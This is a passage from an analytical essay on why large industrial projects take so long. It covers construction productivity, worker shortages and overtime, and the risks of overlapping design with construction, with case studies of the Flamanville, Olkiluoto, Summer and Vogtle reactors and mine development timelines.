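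Housing is a poor guide to productivity in building power plants and chip fabs, and productivity growth appears stronger in some other types of construction. In 2018, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) examined four types that each had a matching price index and found labour productivity growth in all but highways. For industrial buildings, BLS's *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025) reports that productivity rose 45.7 percent in 2023 and 16 percent in 2024, or 69 percent over the two years. Crews almost certainly did not become that much faster. The figures leave out the hours of subcontractors, who do much of the piping and wiring in a factory, and BLS has found that growth is usually lower when it includes those hours.

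Studies of individual construction tasks also disagree. Garcia and Molloy cite a comparison of 200 tasks in which output per hour rose by an average of 31 percent between 1976 and 1998. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, reports no average improvement across 40 tasks in cost guides from 1954, 1985 and 2003. Construction productivity has probably been flat or grown slowly, and even the optimistic long-run estimates of its growth are far below the growth in manufacturing.

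### Small firms and local rules

Potter blames the stagnation largely on the nature of the work. Every site has different soil, slopes and utility connections, and the United States has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions. A factory can make identical parts, but they have to be small enough to transport, and crews then have to join them on site.

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because homes built per construction worker rose steeply from the mid-1930s to about 1970. They argue that local land-use rules then made large projects harder to approve, so builders took on smaller projects, stayed small and had less reason to invest in new methods. Firms with fewer than five employees account for two fifths of employment in building new single-family homes, compared with 2 percent in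 manufacturing. Housebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20.

They calculate that if half of this link between size and productivity is causal, housebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes. The half is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower because efficient firms also tend to grow. Regional evidence gives some support to the role of regulation. Garcia and Molloy found that productivity fell most in places with tight limits on building, and that slow permits had the strongest link of any type of rule. Large power plants would probably gain less than housing from bigger firms because they already have large main contractors.

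### What workers wait for

Industrial plants may have more to gain from cutting the hours that workers spend waiting. In work sampling, observers measure these hours by walking around a site at random times and noting what each worker is doing. They count welding a pipe or pulling a cable as direct work. Other categories include reading drawings, fetching tools and materials, walking, and waiting for instructions or for another crew to finish.

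In *Determining the Relationship between Direct Work and Construction Labor Productivity*, Neve, Wandahl and colleagues (2020) collected 313 measurements of direct work taken at American and Canadian sites between 1972 and 2010. The yearly averages lie between 30 and 65 percent of working time.

Suppose a pipefitter's ten-hour day consists of 4.5 hours of direct work, an hour of preparation, an hour of walking, half an hour of breaks, and three hours of waiting and fetching. The pipefitter may be waiting because a valve is in the wrong storage yard, or because nobody has put up the scaffolding. A planner could have found either problem days earlier. If better planning cut the three hours to two, direct work would rise from 45 to 55 percent of the day. Planning can recover much less of the time crews lose to high winds.

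Raising the share of working time spent on direct work from 45 to 55 percent gives 22 percent more direct work, which could shorten 18 months of site works by just over three months. Data from Neve and colleagues suggest a smaller gain. They compared yearly averages of direct work with output per hour across the whole construction industry, and by their equation the same increase goes with only about 5 percent more output per hour, which would save less than a month. Direct work explained about 20 percent of the variation in output per hour. The yearly averages come from a small number of sites, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is, but both measures could also have changed over the decades for unrelated reasons.

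In *Labor Productivity and Work Sampling* (1991), Thomas found no relationship between direct work and productivity in seven sets of data, mostly from nuclear plant construction. In one set, direct work was highest in winter and during start-up and testing, which he thought made no sense if direct work measured efficiency. Work sampling also records a welder as equally busy whether the joint is new or being redone because of a late design change.

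Trials have nevertheless reduced the waiting. In activity analysis, a team samples the work, fixes the largest cause of lost time and samples again. Neve and colleagues cite trials in which activity analysis raised direct work by several percentage points. Under another method, the Last Planner System, foremen commit each week only to tasks whose drawings, materials and space are ready. Companies are more likely to publish trials that succeed, and an increase in direct work does not show that a project finished sooner. The shorter maintenance shutdowns at DuPont's Louisville works are better evidence that planning saves time.

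### Whether there are enough craft workers

Contractors say they cannot find enough skilled workers. The *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, by the contractors' trade association AGC and NCCER, which develops craft training, covers 1,830 respondents in the United States. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81 percent had trouble filling them. Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42 percent of firms, compared with 29 percent for electrical equipment and 26 percent for approvals or inspectors. The survey did not measure how long the delays lasted, so these figures count short and long delays equally.

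Many of the shortage estimates come from trade associations, which have an interest in the results. AGC uses the survey to ask for more public money for training and a visa programme for construction workers. In the same survey, 37 percent of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5 percent over the past year, slightly more than had expanded it by that much.

Official data do not show a general shortage of construction workers. Construction firms had 227,000 openings in October 2025, about 46,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to BLS figures in BuiltWorlds' *Industry at a Glance*. In November, 431,000 construction workers were unemployed, nearly two for every October opening. By January 2026, 742,000 were unemployed, a rate of 6.9 percent, according to AGC's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment, 2022-2025* (2026). Construction unemployment normally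 rises in winter, but the rate was also higher than in January 2025, when it was 6.5 percent.

Particular trades can still be scarce when other construction workers are unemployed, because those workers may lack the right skills or live too far from the site. Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026) reports that construction wages were growing faster than those in the rest of the private sector, which fits a shortage of some skills. Data centres are part of the reason, because they often pay contractors better than other work does. Fortune (2026) reports that this makes shortages worse for factories, apartments and hospitals. A power plant that offers higher wages may get its electricians sooner, but it has to take them from another project.

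Training more electricians and welders takes years. An American apprentice usually needs four or five years of paid work and classes to qualify as an electrician. A welding student can learn basic joints in months, but high-pressure pipework usually takes years more practice, and contractors test welders on the types of joint and metal they will work with. If the owner of the invented plant had sponsored apprentice electricians on the first day of front-end engineering, they would have qualified between months 48 and 60, in time for part of the site works. Better software might shorten classroom training or guide less experienced workers through a task, but apprentices would still need hands-on practice.

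### Why twice the workers do not halve the time

Even when enough skilled workers are available, adding more of them eventually stops shortening the job. At the $1 billion plant, 2,000 workers would finish in nine months if each worker's output stayed the same. But they would share the same corridors, lifts and cranes, and the contractor would need about twice as many foremen. Experienced supervisors are scarce too. In AGC and NCCER's survey, 75 percent of firms with openings for superintendents, who run the site day to day, had trouble filling them. If crowding and weaker supervision cut each worker's output by 30 percent, the job would take almost 13 months instead of nine and use 43 percent more labour.

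Overtime avoids the crowding, but it also reduces output per hour. Thomas and Raynar (1997), in *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity*, studied 121 weeks of work on four industrial projects and found that efficiency fell by 10 to 15 percent when crews worked 50 or 60 hours a week. At a 15 percent loss, a 60-hour week produces as much as 51 normal hours, so work that takes 18 months at 40 hours a week would take about 14 months. With overtime paid at one and a half times the normal rate, each unit of work would cost 37 percent more in wages. Thomas and Raynar attributed the loss mainly to the projects' inability to supply materials, tools, equipment and information fast enough for the longer week, rather than to fatigue, so better planning might have prevented some of it.

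## Overlapping design with construction

An owner who needs a plant sooner can also fast-track it by starting construction before the design is complete. Manufacturers developing new products overlap tasks in much the same way and call it concurrent engineering.

Besides releasing the foundation drawings first, the team can order a compressor from preliminary data and settle the details with the vendor later. It can also fix interfaces early, such as where each pipe will cross from one building to the next, so that the designers of both buildings can work independently. These methods all rely on guesses about unfinished work. If the upper floors turn out heavier than the engineers assumed, crews may have to break out the foundations and pour bigger ones.

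*Successful Delivery of Flash Track Projects*, from the Construction Industry Institute, describes a more extreme form of overlap in which teams also split the work within each phase into packages and do them in parallel. Owners choose it mainly to reach the market first, to rebuild after an emergency or to comply with a regulation. The institute recommends buying the most important equipment before the main engineering work begins.

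### Which tasks can overlap

*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) presents a model for deciding when to overlap two tasks, using electronic pagers and car doors as examples. The model uses two properties, evolution and sensitivity. Evolution is how quickly the information from the first (upstream) task settles. It is fast if engineers fix a tank's diameter in the first month of a four-month task, and slow if the diameter could still change in the last week. Sensitivity is how much of the second (downstream) task people must redo when that information changes. Redrawing a cable route may take an hour, while moving anchor bolts already set in concrete may take weeks.

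The strategies in the table follow the summary in Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann (2006), *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities*. The examples are invented.

| Upstream information | Downstream work | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles fast | Not sensitive | Share preliminary information and also finalise it early | A standard warehouse design, then levelling the site |
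| Settles slowly | Not sensitive | Start from preliminary information and update it | A pipe layout, then a bulk order for common pipe sizes |
| Settles fast | Sensitive | Finalise the information early, then start | The loads of a familiar machine, then its foundation |
| Settles slowly | Sensitive | Split the tasks into smaller ones and overlap those that allow it | A new chemical process, then its reactor vessel |

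Bogus and her co-authors interviewed 16 design professionals about roads, water treatment plants and building services, and found several ways to make two tasks easier to overlap. Highway engineers fixed the design criteria for bridges early, used standard girders and assumed generous sizes for storm drains. Steel buyers placed orders based on preliminary information. These methods usually raise costs. For example, a drain sized on a generous assumption is probably bigger than it needs to be.

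Guessing high doesn't always work. Suppose engineers are comparing several routes for a pipeline while others choose its pump. If the pump will run near the edge of its range, a small change of route could require a different pump, and an oversized pump might not work either. For such cases, Bogus and colleagues recommend designing several pumps in parallel and dropping the unsuitable ones as the choice of route narrows, a method that Toyota first used for cars. Paying people to draw the extra designs is expensive, but software could produce them cheaply.

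Design information takes longer to become final when engineers compare many alternatives, have many constraints to satisfy, or need data and comments from outside. Faster thinking would help with the first two, but much less with the third, such as when a vendor has not yet certified a machine's loads. A chip maker that largely repeats its last fab can overlap design and construction more safely than the builder of a new type of nuclear reactor, whose design takes longer to settle and whose safety case ties many parts together.

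### When the gamble pays

Another invented plant needs 12 months of design and 24 of construction, and none of its equipment has a long delivery time. It takes 36 months if construction starts as soon as the design is complete. Starting construction six months earlier cuts that to 30 months, unless a late design change forces crews to redo some of their work. In this example, such rework has a 25 percent chance of happening and would add eight months and $40 million.

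expected time = 36 − 6 + (0.25 × 8) = 32 months

The overlap saves four months on average. If each month of earlier production is worth $10 million, the owner gains $40 million and pays an expected $10 million for rework, so the overlap is worth the risk. A $40 million rework bill would be 10 percent of a $400 million construction contract, which is large but plausible. *Modeling the Impact of Design Rework on Transportation Infrastructure Construction Project Performance* cites earlier research in which rework raised construction costs by up to 12.4 percent of the contract price.

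The owner breaks even when the value of the time gained equals the expected loss from rework:

break-even probability = (months of overlap × value of a month) ÷ (months of rework × value of a month + cost of rework)

The break-even chance of rework is 60 ÷ (80 + 40), or 50 percent. If the owner cared only about time, it would be 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent. If a month were worth only $2 million, it would fall to about 21 percent, so an owner facing a 25 percent chance of rework should wait for the finished drawings.

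If design became ten times faster and took 1.2 months, overlapping half of it with construction would save only 0.6 months, or about 18 days, worth $6 million. The break-even probability would then depend on how much damage a late change could still do.

| Rework after a late change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 8 months and $40 million, as before | 5% |
| 2 months and $10 million | 20% |
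| 0.8 months and $4 million, one tenth of before | 50% |

Crews could work from unfinished drawings for only 18 days, so they would have much less to redo. But some costs, such as cancelling an order or bringing a piling rig back to the site, do not shrink with the number of days, so the break-even probability would probably fall below 50 percent. Even without any rework, the overlap would save less than three weeks, and many owners would prefer to finish the design first.

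### Errors that count as finished work

The example assumes that the team learns of a design change as soon as the design is complete. In practice, many errors stay hidden for longer. *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) describes how this happens using system dynamics, a type of simulation that tracks flows of work and the feedback between them.

In Cooper's model, unlike in an ordinary plan, a task marked "done" may have to be redone. Only a fraction of tasks are done correctly, and he calls this fraction quality. The rest contain unnoticed errors and count as done until a later task or a test exposes them. Some of the corrections are wrong too, so a task can be redone several times.

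Suppose engineers produce 100 drawings with a quality of 0.8. They report that all 100 are finished, but 20 contain errors. When they redo those 20, they get 16 right and four wrong, and so on. The total number of drawings they produce is:

100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

At a quality of 0.5, they would have to produce 200, and half the effort would be rework. Cooper, a consultant who had analysed dozens of development projects, wrote that rework often takes most of the effort. In a companion article, Cooper gives the example of a project that managers report as 90 percent complete when only 70 percent of the work is done. The project can seem stuck at 90 percent for a long time while the team finds and fixes the rest.

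Overlap makes hidden errors more expensive to fix. If a wrong load on one drawing goes unnoticed for three months, other engineers may use it in their own drawings, a factory may cut steel to match, and crews may pour concrete for it. Cooper found that later rework multiplied more when tasks ran in parallel on a tight schedule. *Dynamic Planning and Control Methodology for Design/Build Fast-Track Construction Projects* (Peña-Mora and Li, 2001) built the same kind of simulation into a planning method for fast-tracked projects, so that a schedule could absorb unforeseen changes without major interruptions.

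A finished design can contain hidden errors as well. *Inter-phase Feedbacks in Construction Projects* (Parvan, Rahmandad and Haghani) examined 30 university buildings with budgets of $0.5 million to $60 million. The owner had completed each design before hiring a builder, to avoid the risks of overlap. Planned design averaged 11 to 12 months and planned construction 28 to 32 months, close to the example above. On average, construction still took 40 to 50 percent longer than planned.

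The researchers fitted a rework model to 15 of the buildings and tested it on the other 15. In the fitted model, about a fifth of design work contained errors on average. Undiscovered errors slowed construction according to this formula, where u is undiscovered design rework as a share of the original design work:

construction speed = normal speed ÷ (1 + u)^1.26

If u is 10 percent, crews work about 11 percent more slowly, although the range of exponents that Parvan and colleagues consider plausible gives 5 to 14 percent. The model estimates these errors from cost and schedule records, since nobody counted them directly. It predicted the spread of results on the 15 test buildings well, but all 30 buildings belonged to one institution.

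The model also suggests that construction exposes design errors. In it, an error takes less than half as long to discover at the end of construction as at the start. If so, an owner who finishes the design quickly before building may still discover some mistakes only on site. Software that checked drawings against each other could find many of these mistakes earlier, but probably not a wrong assumption about the ground.

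### Results on real projects

*Fast-tracking's impact on project change* (Ibbs, Lee and Li, 1998) examined 108 construction projects and found that those heavily fast-tracked, with design and construction overlapping, generally had no more change than those without any fast-tracking. But owners may have fast-tracked mainly the projects whose designs they already understood. A change can also cost far more after the concrete has set, so projects with the same amount of change may still have needed different amounts of rework.

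The largest reported time savings appear in comparisons of contract types. Under design-bid-build, the owner chooses a builder once the design is nearly finished, as at the university buildings. Under design-build, one firm or team does both jobs, which makes overlap easier. *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance* (Molenaar and Franz, 2018) compared 212 American buildings completed after 2008, including 81 design-build and 53 design-bid-build projects. After adjustment for differences such as size and building type, design-build teams completed floor area 102 percent faster, counting from the start of design, which means finishing the same building in about half the time. The cost per square foot was almost the same, and cost growth was slightly lower.

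Overlap can explain only part of design-build's speed advantage. Design-build teams were 36 percent faster during construction alone, and starting early does not by itself make crews build faster. Design-build also avoids the months an owner spends collecting bids after the design is finished. In interviews about the best-performing projects, people often mentioned that the owner had worked with the same architect or contractor before. Contract type is also an imperfect measure of overlap, since 17 projects at public colleges in Quebec combined fast-tracking with design-bid-build (Petrosyan, 2020).

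The ratios would be hard to apply to a power plant. Only 5 percent of the buildings were heavy industrial. If both ratios held for the 36-month plant, it would take 17.8 months in total, with 17.6 months spent on construction. That would leave less than a week for design before construction began.

In *Time and cost performance of design build projects*, more than 75 percent of design-build projects finished on schedule or early, but more than half went over budget. Overlapping is popular, but *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, a study of the electronics industry, notes that very few studies within a single industry had confirmed statistically that it speeds up product development.

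CII's *Best Practices for Design in Fast-Track Projects* explains that designers on fast-track projects work from incomplete data and have no time to go back and check their assumptions. Design on these projects seems to keep to schedule better when teams do more front-end planning and spend more time on it, according to CII's *Best Modern Practices for Design in Fast Track Projects*. Faster design would let teams do that planning and check their assumptions without delaying the start of construction.

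### What faster design adds

Overlap and faster design both save time by letting construction start sooner, so combining them saves less than the sum of their separate savings. In the example, making design ten times faster with no overlap cuts the total to 25.2 months.

| Owner's present practice | Months now | Months with faster design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 36 | 25.2 | 10.8 |
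| Six months of overlap, including expected rework | 32 | 25.2 | 6.8 |

The owner who already overlaps saves four months less, because the gamble was already saving four months on average:

saving = reduction in design time − overlap given up + expected rework avoided = 10.8 − 6 + 2 = 6.8 months

This owner also avoids the expected $10 million of rework and the risk that the project takes 38 months. If the project would have avoided rework anyway, faster design saves only 4.8 months. Subtracting the whole design phase from a fast-tracked project's lead time therefore overstates the gain from faster design.

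Neither method saves time if the design work is not on the critical path, as with detailed engineering at the plant with the slow machine.

Faster design would not remove every reason to overlap design with construction. Even if every other drawing were finished, a compressor's foundation drawings would have to wait for the vendor's certified loads, so an owner in a hurry might pour the foundation early using assumed loads.

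## Nuclear plants begun before the design was finished

Nuclear construction resumed in Western Europe and the United States in the 2000s and 2010s with two new designs, the French EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000. At four sites, builders poured the first concrete before engineers had finished the design. Times in the table run from first concrete to commercial operation unless otherwise noted.

| Reactor | First concrete | State of the design | Months planned | Months taken |
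|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | 2005 | Intensive design work had begun less than two years earlier | 48 | About 210 |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | December 2007 | 40% complete, in the owner's estimate | 54 | 204 to grid connection |
| V.C. Summer 2, South Carolina (AP1000) | March 2013 | Westinghouse declared its part complete 25 months later | About 48 | Abandoned after 52 |
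| Vogtle 3, Georgia (AP1000) | March 2013 | The same | About 56 | 124 |

### Flamanville 3

Jean-Martin Folz reviewed the overruns at Flamanville for the French utility EDF. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), found that detailed engineering had barely begun when EDF approved the project in 2006. EDF's managers expected to finish 40 percent of the design studies before pouring the first concrete, leaving 3 million of 5 million engineering hours to complete. By 2015, they had raised their estimate of the total to 22 million hours.

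Even if the engineers had worked the first 2 million hours by then, that would have been only 9 percent of 22 million. This figure is somewhat too low, because the delay created some of the later work. EDF attributed 44 percent of the growth in engineering cost to delay. If delay accounted for the same share of the growth in hours, the design would have needed about 14.5 million hours without it, and 2 million hours would have been about 14 percent of that total.

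The error also left EDF with far too few engineers. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, 3 million hours of work would take about 420 people over the 54 months planned for construction, while 20 million hours would take about 2,800.

As the detailed design, safety studies and suppliers' engineering caught up with construction, they led to about 4,500 required modifications. EDF had to define eight successive versions of the whole plant, although Folz thought a well-prepared project should need three at most. Contractors received changing instructions and had to rework equipment they had already installed.

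Weld problems caused other delays, and finishing the design sooner would have saved little of that time. Inspectors had passed the welds on the brackets that hold the main crane, but many turned out to be defective. A new supplier had to design and make replacements, which took more than a year. EDF later had to repair welds on the main steam pipes, and between July 2018 and October 2019 its forecast date for loading fuel moved from late 2019 to late 2022.

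Comparing Flamanville with its 54-month plan also exaggerates the overrun. Civaux 2, the last reactor EDF started before Flamanville, took 98 months from first concrete to fuel loading. Flamanville took 197 months, about twice as long as Civaux 2 and more than three and a half times as long as planned.

### Olkiluoto 3

The Finnish utility TVO signed its contract for Olkiluoto 3 on 19 December 2003 and applied for a construction licence 20 days later. Jukka Laaksonen, then head of the Finnish nuclear regulator STUK, writes that intensive design began only after that. In *Lessons for the next NPP projects* (2011), he gives three main reasons why the nuclear part of the plant was already about four years late: an overambitious schedule, too little design before construction, and managers without experience of large projects. Nuclear Engineering International reports that STUK investigators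 had found in 2006 that the project had underestimated the design work needed.

Finnish rules made late drawings especially disruptive, because the regulator, STUK, had to inspect and approve the design documents for the most safety-critical structures and components before anyone could manufacture them. The vendor was not used to this, and it had to recruit many of its designers after construction had begun. Some design changes that the owner and STUK had agreed on never reached the manufacturer.

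At Olkiluoto 3, as at Flamanville, some of the trouble came from work on the site. While pouring the base slab in 2005, the contractor changed the concrete mix to stop the pumps clogging. The owner and the regulator learned of this months later, according to STUK (2023). World Nuclear News' *New operation date for Olkiluoto 3* describes the problem with the concrete as the most significant cause of early delay.

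Laaksonen thought the builders could have finished the turbine building close to the original schedule. It had the same site and owner as the nuclear part, so neither the site nor the owner can explain the nuclear part's whole delay. But the turbine building was ordinary work for its builders and was much more lightly regulated, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from unfinished drawings rather than unfamiliar technology or stricter inspection.

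### From a late drawing to an idle crew

In 2015, the owners of V.C. Summer, through their lawyers, hired the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) shows how design problems affected the construction crews.

In April 2015, Westinghouse declared its detailed design for Summer and Vogtle complete except for about 4 percent. Its partner CB&I, which designed the turbine building and other parts, reported in September that its own share was 82.5 percent complete. Bechtel estimated that the two companies still had 15 to 18 months of detailed design to do. Westinghouse's drawings had more than 1,000 holds, each marking something that nobody could yet buy or build, and these were obstructing procurement and construction.

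The drawings that engineers had issued also underwent more than 600 changes a month. Each morning, a foreman had to collect a package of instructions, drawings and changes from the document office. If anything in it had changed in the previous 24 hours, the office held the package, and the crew could not start until a field engineer had replaced the affected pages. The project's rule was to reissue a drawing after four changes. Bechtel's team looked at ten drawings and found that four of them exceeded this limit, one with 33 changes outstanding.

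Changes to one part often spread to others. Westinghouse had specified main steam pipes with thicker walls than necessary. The extra weight overloaded the pipe supports, so engineers had to redesign them and the anchor where the pipe passes through a wall. Elsewhere, design changes had made reinforcing steel and pipe sections useless after delivery, and these took up space in crowded storage yards.

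Some changes also needed the regulator's consent, because the reactor's certified design fixed details such as wall thicknesses within tight tolerances. Bechtel counted 120 requests to amend the licence. The NRC had approved 37, and the companies had not yet submitted 63. Bechtel thought the companies were handling the known requests well and that the NRC was trying to meet the construction dates. The greater risk was that a crew would discover a discrepancy just before a pour and have to wait for an amendment.

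The crews were completing about 0.5 percent of the work a month, but the schedule required 1 percent and would soon require 2.5 to 3 percent. Design was only part of the reason, as the site also had too few workers, many of them working 58-hour weeks, and its inventory records were 48 percent accurate.

Bechtel was not a neutral judge, since it competed with the contractors it was assessing. It also relied on information from the companies involved, which withheld the commercial terms. According to Construction Dive, the utility SCE&G later disputed the report as regulators prepared to decide how much of the cost its customers should pay. But the counts of changes and holds came largely from the project's own records. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners abandoned both reactors that July.

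### Fifteen years at Vogtle

Vogtle's owners continued the project after the bankruptcy, with Bechtel managing construction. The table breaks down the time from Vogtle 3's combined licence application to the start of commercial operation.

| Phase | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Licence review | March 2008 – February 2012 | 47 |
| Licence to first concrete | February 2012 – March 2013 | 13 |
| Construction to the start of hot testing | March 2013 – April 2021 | 97 |
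| Hot testing | April – July 2021 | 3 |
| Repairs, remaining work and records | July 2021 – October 2022 | 15 |
| Fuel loading to commercial operation | October 2022 – July 2023 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **184** |

The phases overlapped more than the table shows. Crews excavated during the licence review, under an early site permit and a limited permission to start work. Westinghouse's engineers produced drawings during the review and for at least two years after first concrete.

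In hot testing, operators bring the cooling system to its working temperature and pressure before fuel is loaded. This took three months at Vogtle 3, but the plant needed another 15 before it could load fuel. NRC inspectors had found safety-related cables installed too close together, and workers had to correct them. The company also found that many inspection records were missing or incomplete, and it could not load fuel until it had shown the NRC that the plant matched its licence. Independent monitors working for Georgia's utility regulator had warned for years that the company's schedules were unrealistic.

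Missing drawings cannot directly explain most of this delay. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation 99 months after Westinghouse declared the design complete. If the remaining design work took as long as Bechtel expected at Summer, it would have been finished by early 2017, more than six years before commercial operation. Those six years are longer than the whole construction period planned in 2013. Early design problems may have had lasting effects, because crews had to work around half-finished modules and correct old mistakes. But the later delays also involved bad wiring, poor records and a pandemic, which could all have happened with a finished design.

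### Where the money went

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared the cost of a standard American reactor in 1976 and 1987 across 61 categories. Indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase. These include engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, so the figure covers more than design work. The compilers of the cost database blamed new safety rules, constantly changing designs, rework, low morale and too little time between engineering and construction.

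The researchers then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase in its direct cost to research and design, and roughly 70 percent to changes on site. The changes on site include delays from safety inspections, about 30 percent of the total, and efficiency lost for other reasons. The main design change was the move to the AP1000, whose steel containment shell is five times as thick as the earlier one.

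At Vogtle and Summer, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than estimated in the industry's cost guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured cost, not time, and relied partly on judgement to attribute slow work to design, inspection or other causes. A crew waiting for a corrected drawing counts as unproductive labour, so design problems could have caused some of the 70 percent.

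### Other explanations for the overruns

Lost skills explain much of the trouble with welding. Before Flamanville, the last French reactor project had begun in 1991, and experienced welders, inspectors and project managers had since retired. Finishing the design before construction would not have made up for their absence. Inexperience also affected the design offices, where Folz found engineers writing specifications that no manufacturer could meet. The original flatness requirements for Flamanville's base slab and steel lining were technically impossible to meet, which contributed to an 11-month delay.

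The AP1000's prefabricated modules are another possible cause of delay. In May 2014, managers at Summer lifted a large module into the building with up to half of its assembly unfinished, and crews were still working on it 17 months later. They would have worked faster in the assembly hall, with better light and access. Bechtel also reports that the modules' design was incomplete when the companies signed the contract, and that the factories making them kept finding errors in it. Some of the poor fabrication therefore resulted from the incomplete design.

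The contracts made design changes slower to resolve. At Summer, engineers were slow to answer construction crews' questions, which Bechtel attributed mostly to the commercial dispute between Westinghouse and CB&I. EDF had signed many fixed-price contracts based on quantities extrapolated from older reactors. One contractor ended up with 140 percent more pipe than its contract had assumed, and some contracts needed as many as ten amendments. Such claims might have been settled sooner under better contracts, though a more complete design would have prevented many of them.

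New rules mattered too. France tightened its requirements for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, but the regulator did not publish its main guide to meeting them until 2009. EDF attributed 12 percent of the growth in its contract costs and 20 percent of the growth in engineering costs to regulation. Folz calls this breakdown imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Even if the true shares were twice as high, most of the growth would have had other causes.

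American history only weakly supports another explanation, that the first plant of a new design is harder to build than later ones. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied four standard designs that utilities had built repeatedly. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. However, the rules were changing at the same time, and plants with the same type of reactor still differed in other ways.

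### Comparisons with Taishan, Barakah and Vogtle 4

China started two EPRs at Taishan about two years after Flamanville and finished them in 110 and 113 months, against a plan of 52. The builders could use drawings and lessons from both European sites. They also had more space, a project team on site from the beginning and many welders available from other Chinese reactor projects. Taishan shows that builders could complete an EPR much faster than in Europe, but not how much of the difference came from the design.

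Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, is a better example of starting with a known design. A Korean consortium based its four reactors on a plant already under construction in South Korea. Construction of the first took 68 months from first concrete in July 2012, but commercial operation didn't begin until April 2021, 105 months after first concrete. Much of the extra time went on preparing the new operating company and obtaining its licence. Korea's suppliers had also been building reactors continuously, and foreign labour was plentiful, so the effect of design can't be isolated at Barakah either.

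Vogtle 4 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it had the same design, site, owners and regulator as Vogtle 3. It took 125 months from first concrete to commercial operation, almost exactly as long as Vogtle 3. But it went from the start of hot testing to commercial operation in 13 months instead of 27, even though a coolant pump failed during start-up. The crews had learned from the first reactor and spent less time on repairs before loading fuel. The overall durations are a poor measure of learning, because managers gave priority to Vogtle 3 when workers were scarce. The comparison also doesn't test the value of finishing the design first, since both reactors were started with the same incomplete drawings.

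### How much design to finish first

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 2018 study *The Future of Nuclear Energy in a Carbon-Constrained World* recommended completing more of the detailed design before construction and bringing manufacturers and builders into the design team early. Summer shows why the second recommendation matters, because much of its design was complete on paper, but the reinforcing bars were so complex and the tolerances so tight that crews often could not build what was drawn. Designers had made the buildings of both the EPR and the AP1000 more compact to save money, which made them harder to build.

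The percentage of design complete can therefore be misleading. Laaksonen proposed a different test, that builders should always have approved drawings and a construction plan for at least the next six months of work. Bechtel describes a similar American practice up to the 1980s, when engineers usually stayed just ahead of the crews and field engineers could settle many problems themselves. Costs still rose greatly, so a lead of a few months may be necessary but not sufficient.

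Laaksonen also estimated how a longer design phase would affect the total lead time.

| Phase | Olkiluoto 3, as expected in 2011 | Later Finnish plants |
|---|---|---|
| First environmental study to approval in principle | 3.2 years | 2.5–3 years |
| Approval in principle to construction | 2.7 years | 5–5.5 years, including 1.5 of design |
| Construction to fuel loading | 8 years | 5–6 years |
| **Total** | **13.9 years** | **12.5–14.5 years** |

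On these figures, designing first would have saved almost nothing overall, because the time saved on site went into preparation. But Olkiluoto 3 did not load fuel until 2021, about 16 years after it received its construction licence, for a total of about 22 years. Compared with that, the longer preparation would save 7.5 to 9.5 years if the later plants kept to their schedule. Nobody has tested that schedule, because the Finnish companies cancelled the reactors they were planning at the time. If faster engineering cut the 18 months of design to almost nothing, the later plants would take about 11 to 13 years.

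Developers in 2025 and 2026 have cited the maturity of their designs as a reason to expect better results. Westinghouse markets the AP1000 as a finished design with reactors already operating in China and Georgia. Sizewell C in England, whose investors committed the main capital in July 2025, uses the design of the EPRs under construction at Hinkley Point C. Reusing a design in a new country can still require extensive changes. EDF says that British rules required 7,000 changes to the EPR for Hinkley Point C, and that the changed design uses 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete.

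New reactor types have no finished plant to copy. TerraPower may build Kemmerer before its design is final, but its engineers can stay ahead of the crews only if they resolve problems faster than the crews find them. Westinghouse and CB&I failed to do this at Summer, where crews submitted an average of about 246 design change requests per reporting period between May and September 2015 and engineers closed about 220.

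## The schedule of a mine from discovery to full output

No two ore deposits are alike, so a mining company has to find out what lies underground before it knows what to build, whereas a nuclear developer can sometimes reuse an earlier design. Manalo (2023), an analyst at the data company S&P Global, found that 127 metal mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production. *Mine development times*, by three other S&P analysts (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), divides that average into 11.9 years of exploration and studies, 1.5 years until the decision to build, and 2.3 years of construction. Crux Investor's *17.9-Year Discovery-to-Mine Timeline Leaves Little New Supply Before 2030* attributes a nearly identical split to S&P, of 12.3, 1.7 and 2.3 years.

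### From the first drill hole to the first ore

| Stage | What happens | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Drilling finds metal that might be worth mining | Geology, luck, exploration budgets |
| Definition drilling | Rigs drill many more holes to measure the deposit's size and grade (metal content) | Rigs, depth, weather, money |
| Metallurgical tests | Laboratories and pilot plants try to extract the metal | Collecting ore samples, chemical reactions |
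| Studies | Engineers design the mine and estimate its cost and profit | Drilling and test results, design work |
| Permits | Authorities examine the mine's effects | Field surveys, law, negotiation |
| Financing | The owner raises the capital | Metal prices, lenders' confidence |
| Construction | Crews strip rock from a pit or sink shafts, and build the processing plant, roads and power lines | Rock, labour, equipment, distance from towns |
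| First ore | The plant processes its first ore | Commissioning |
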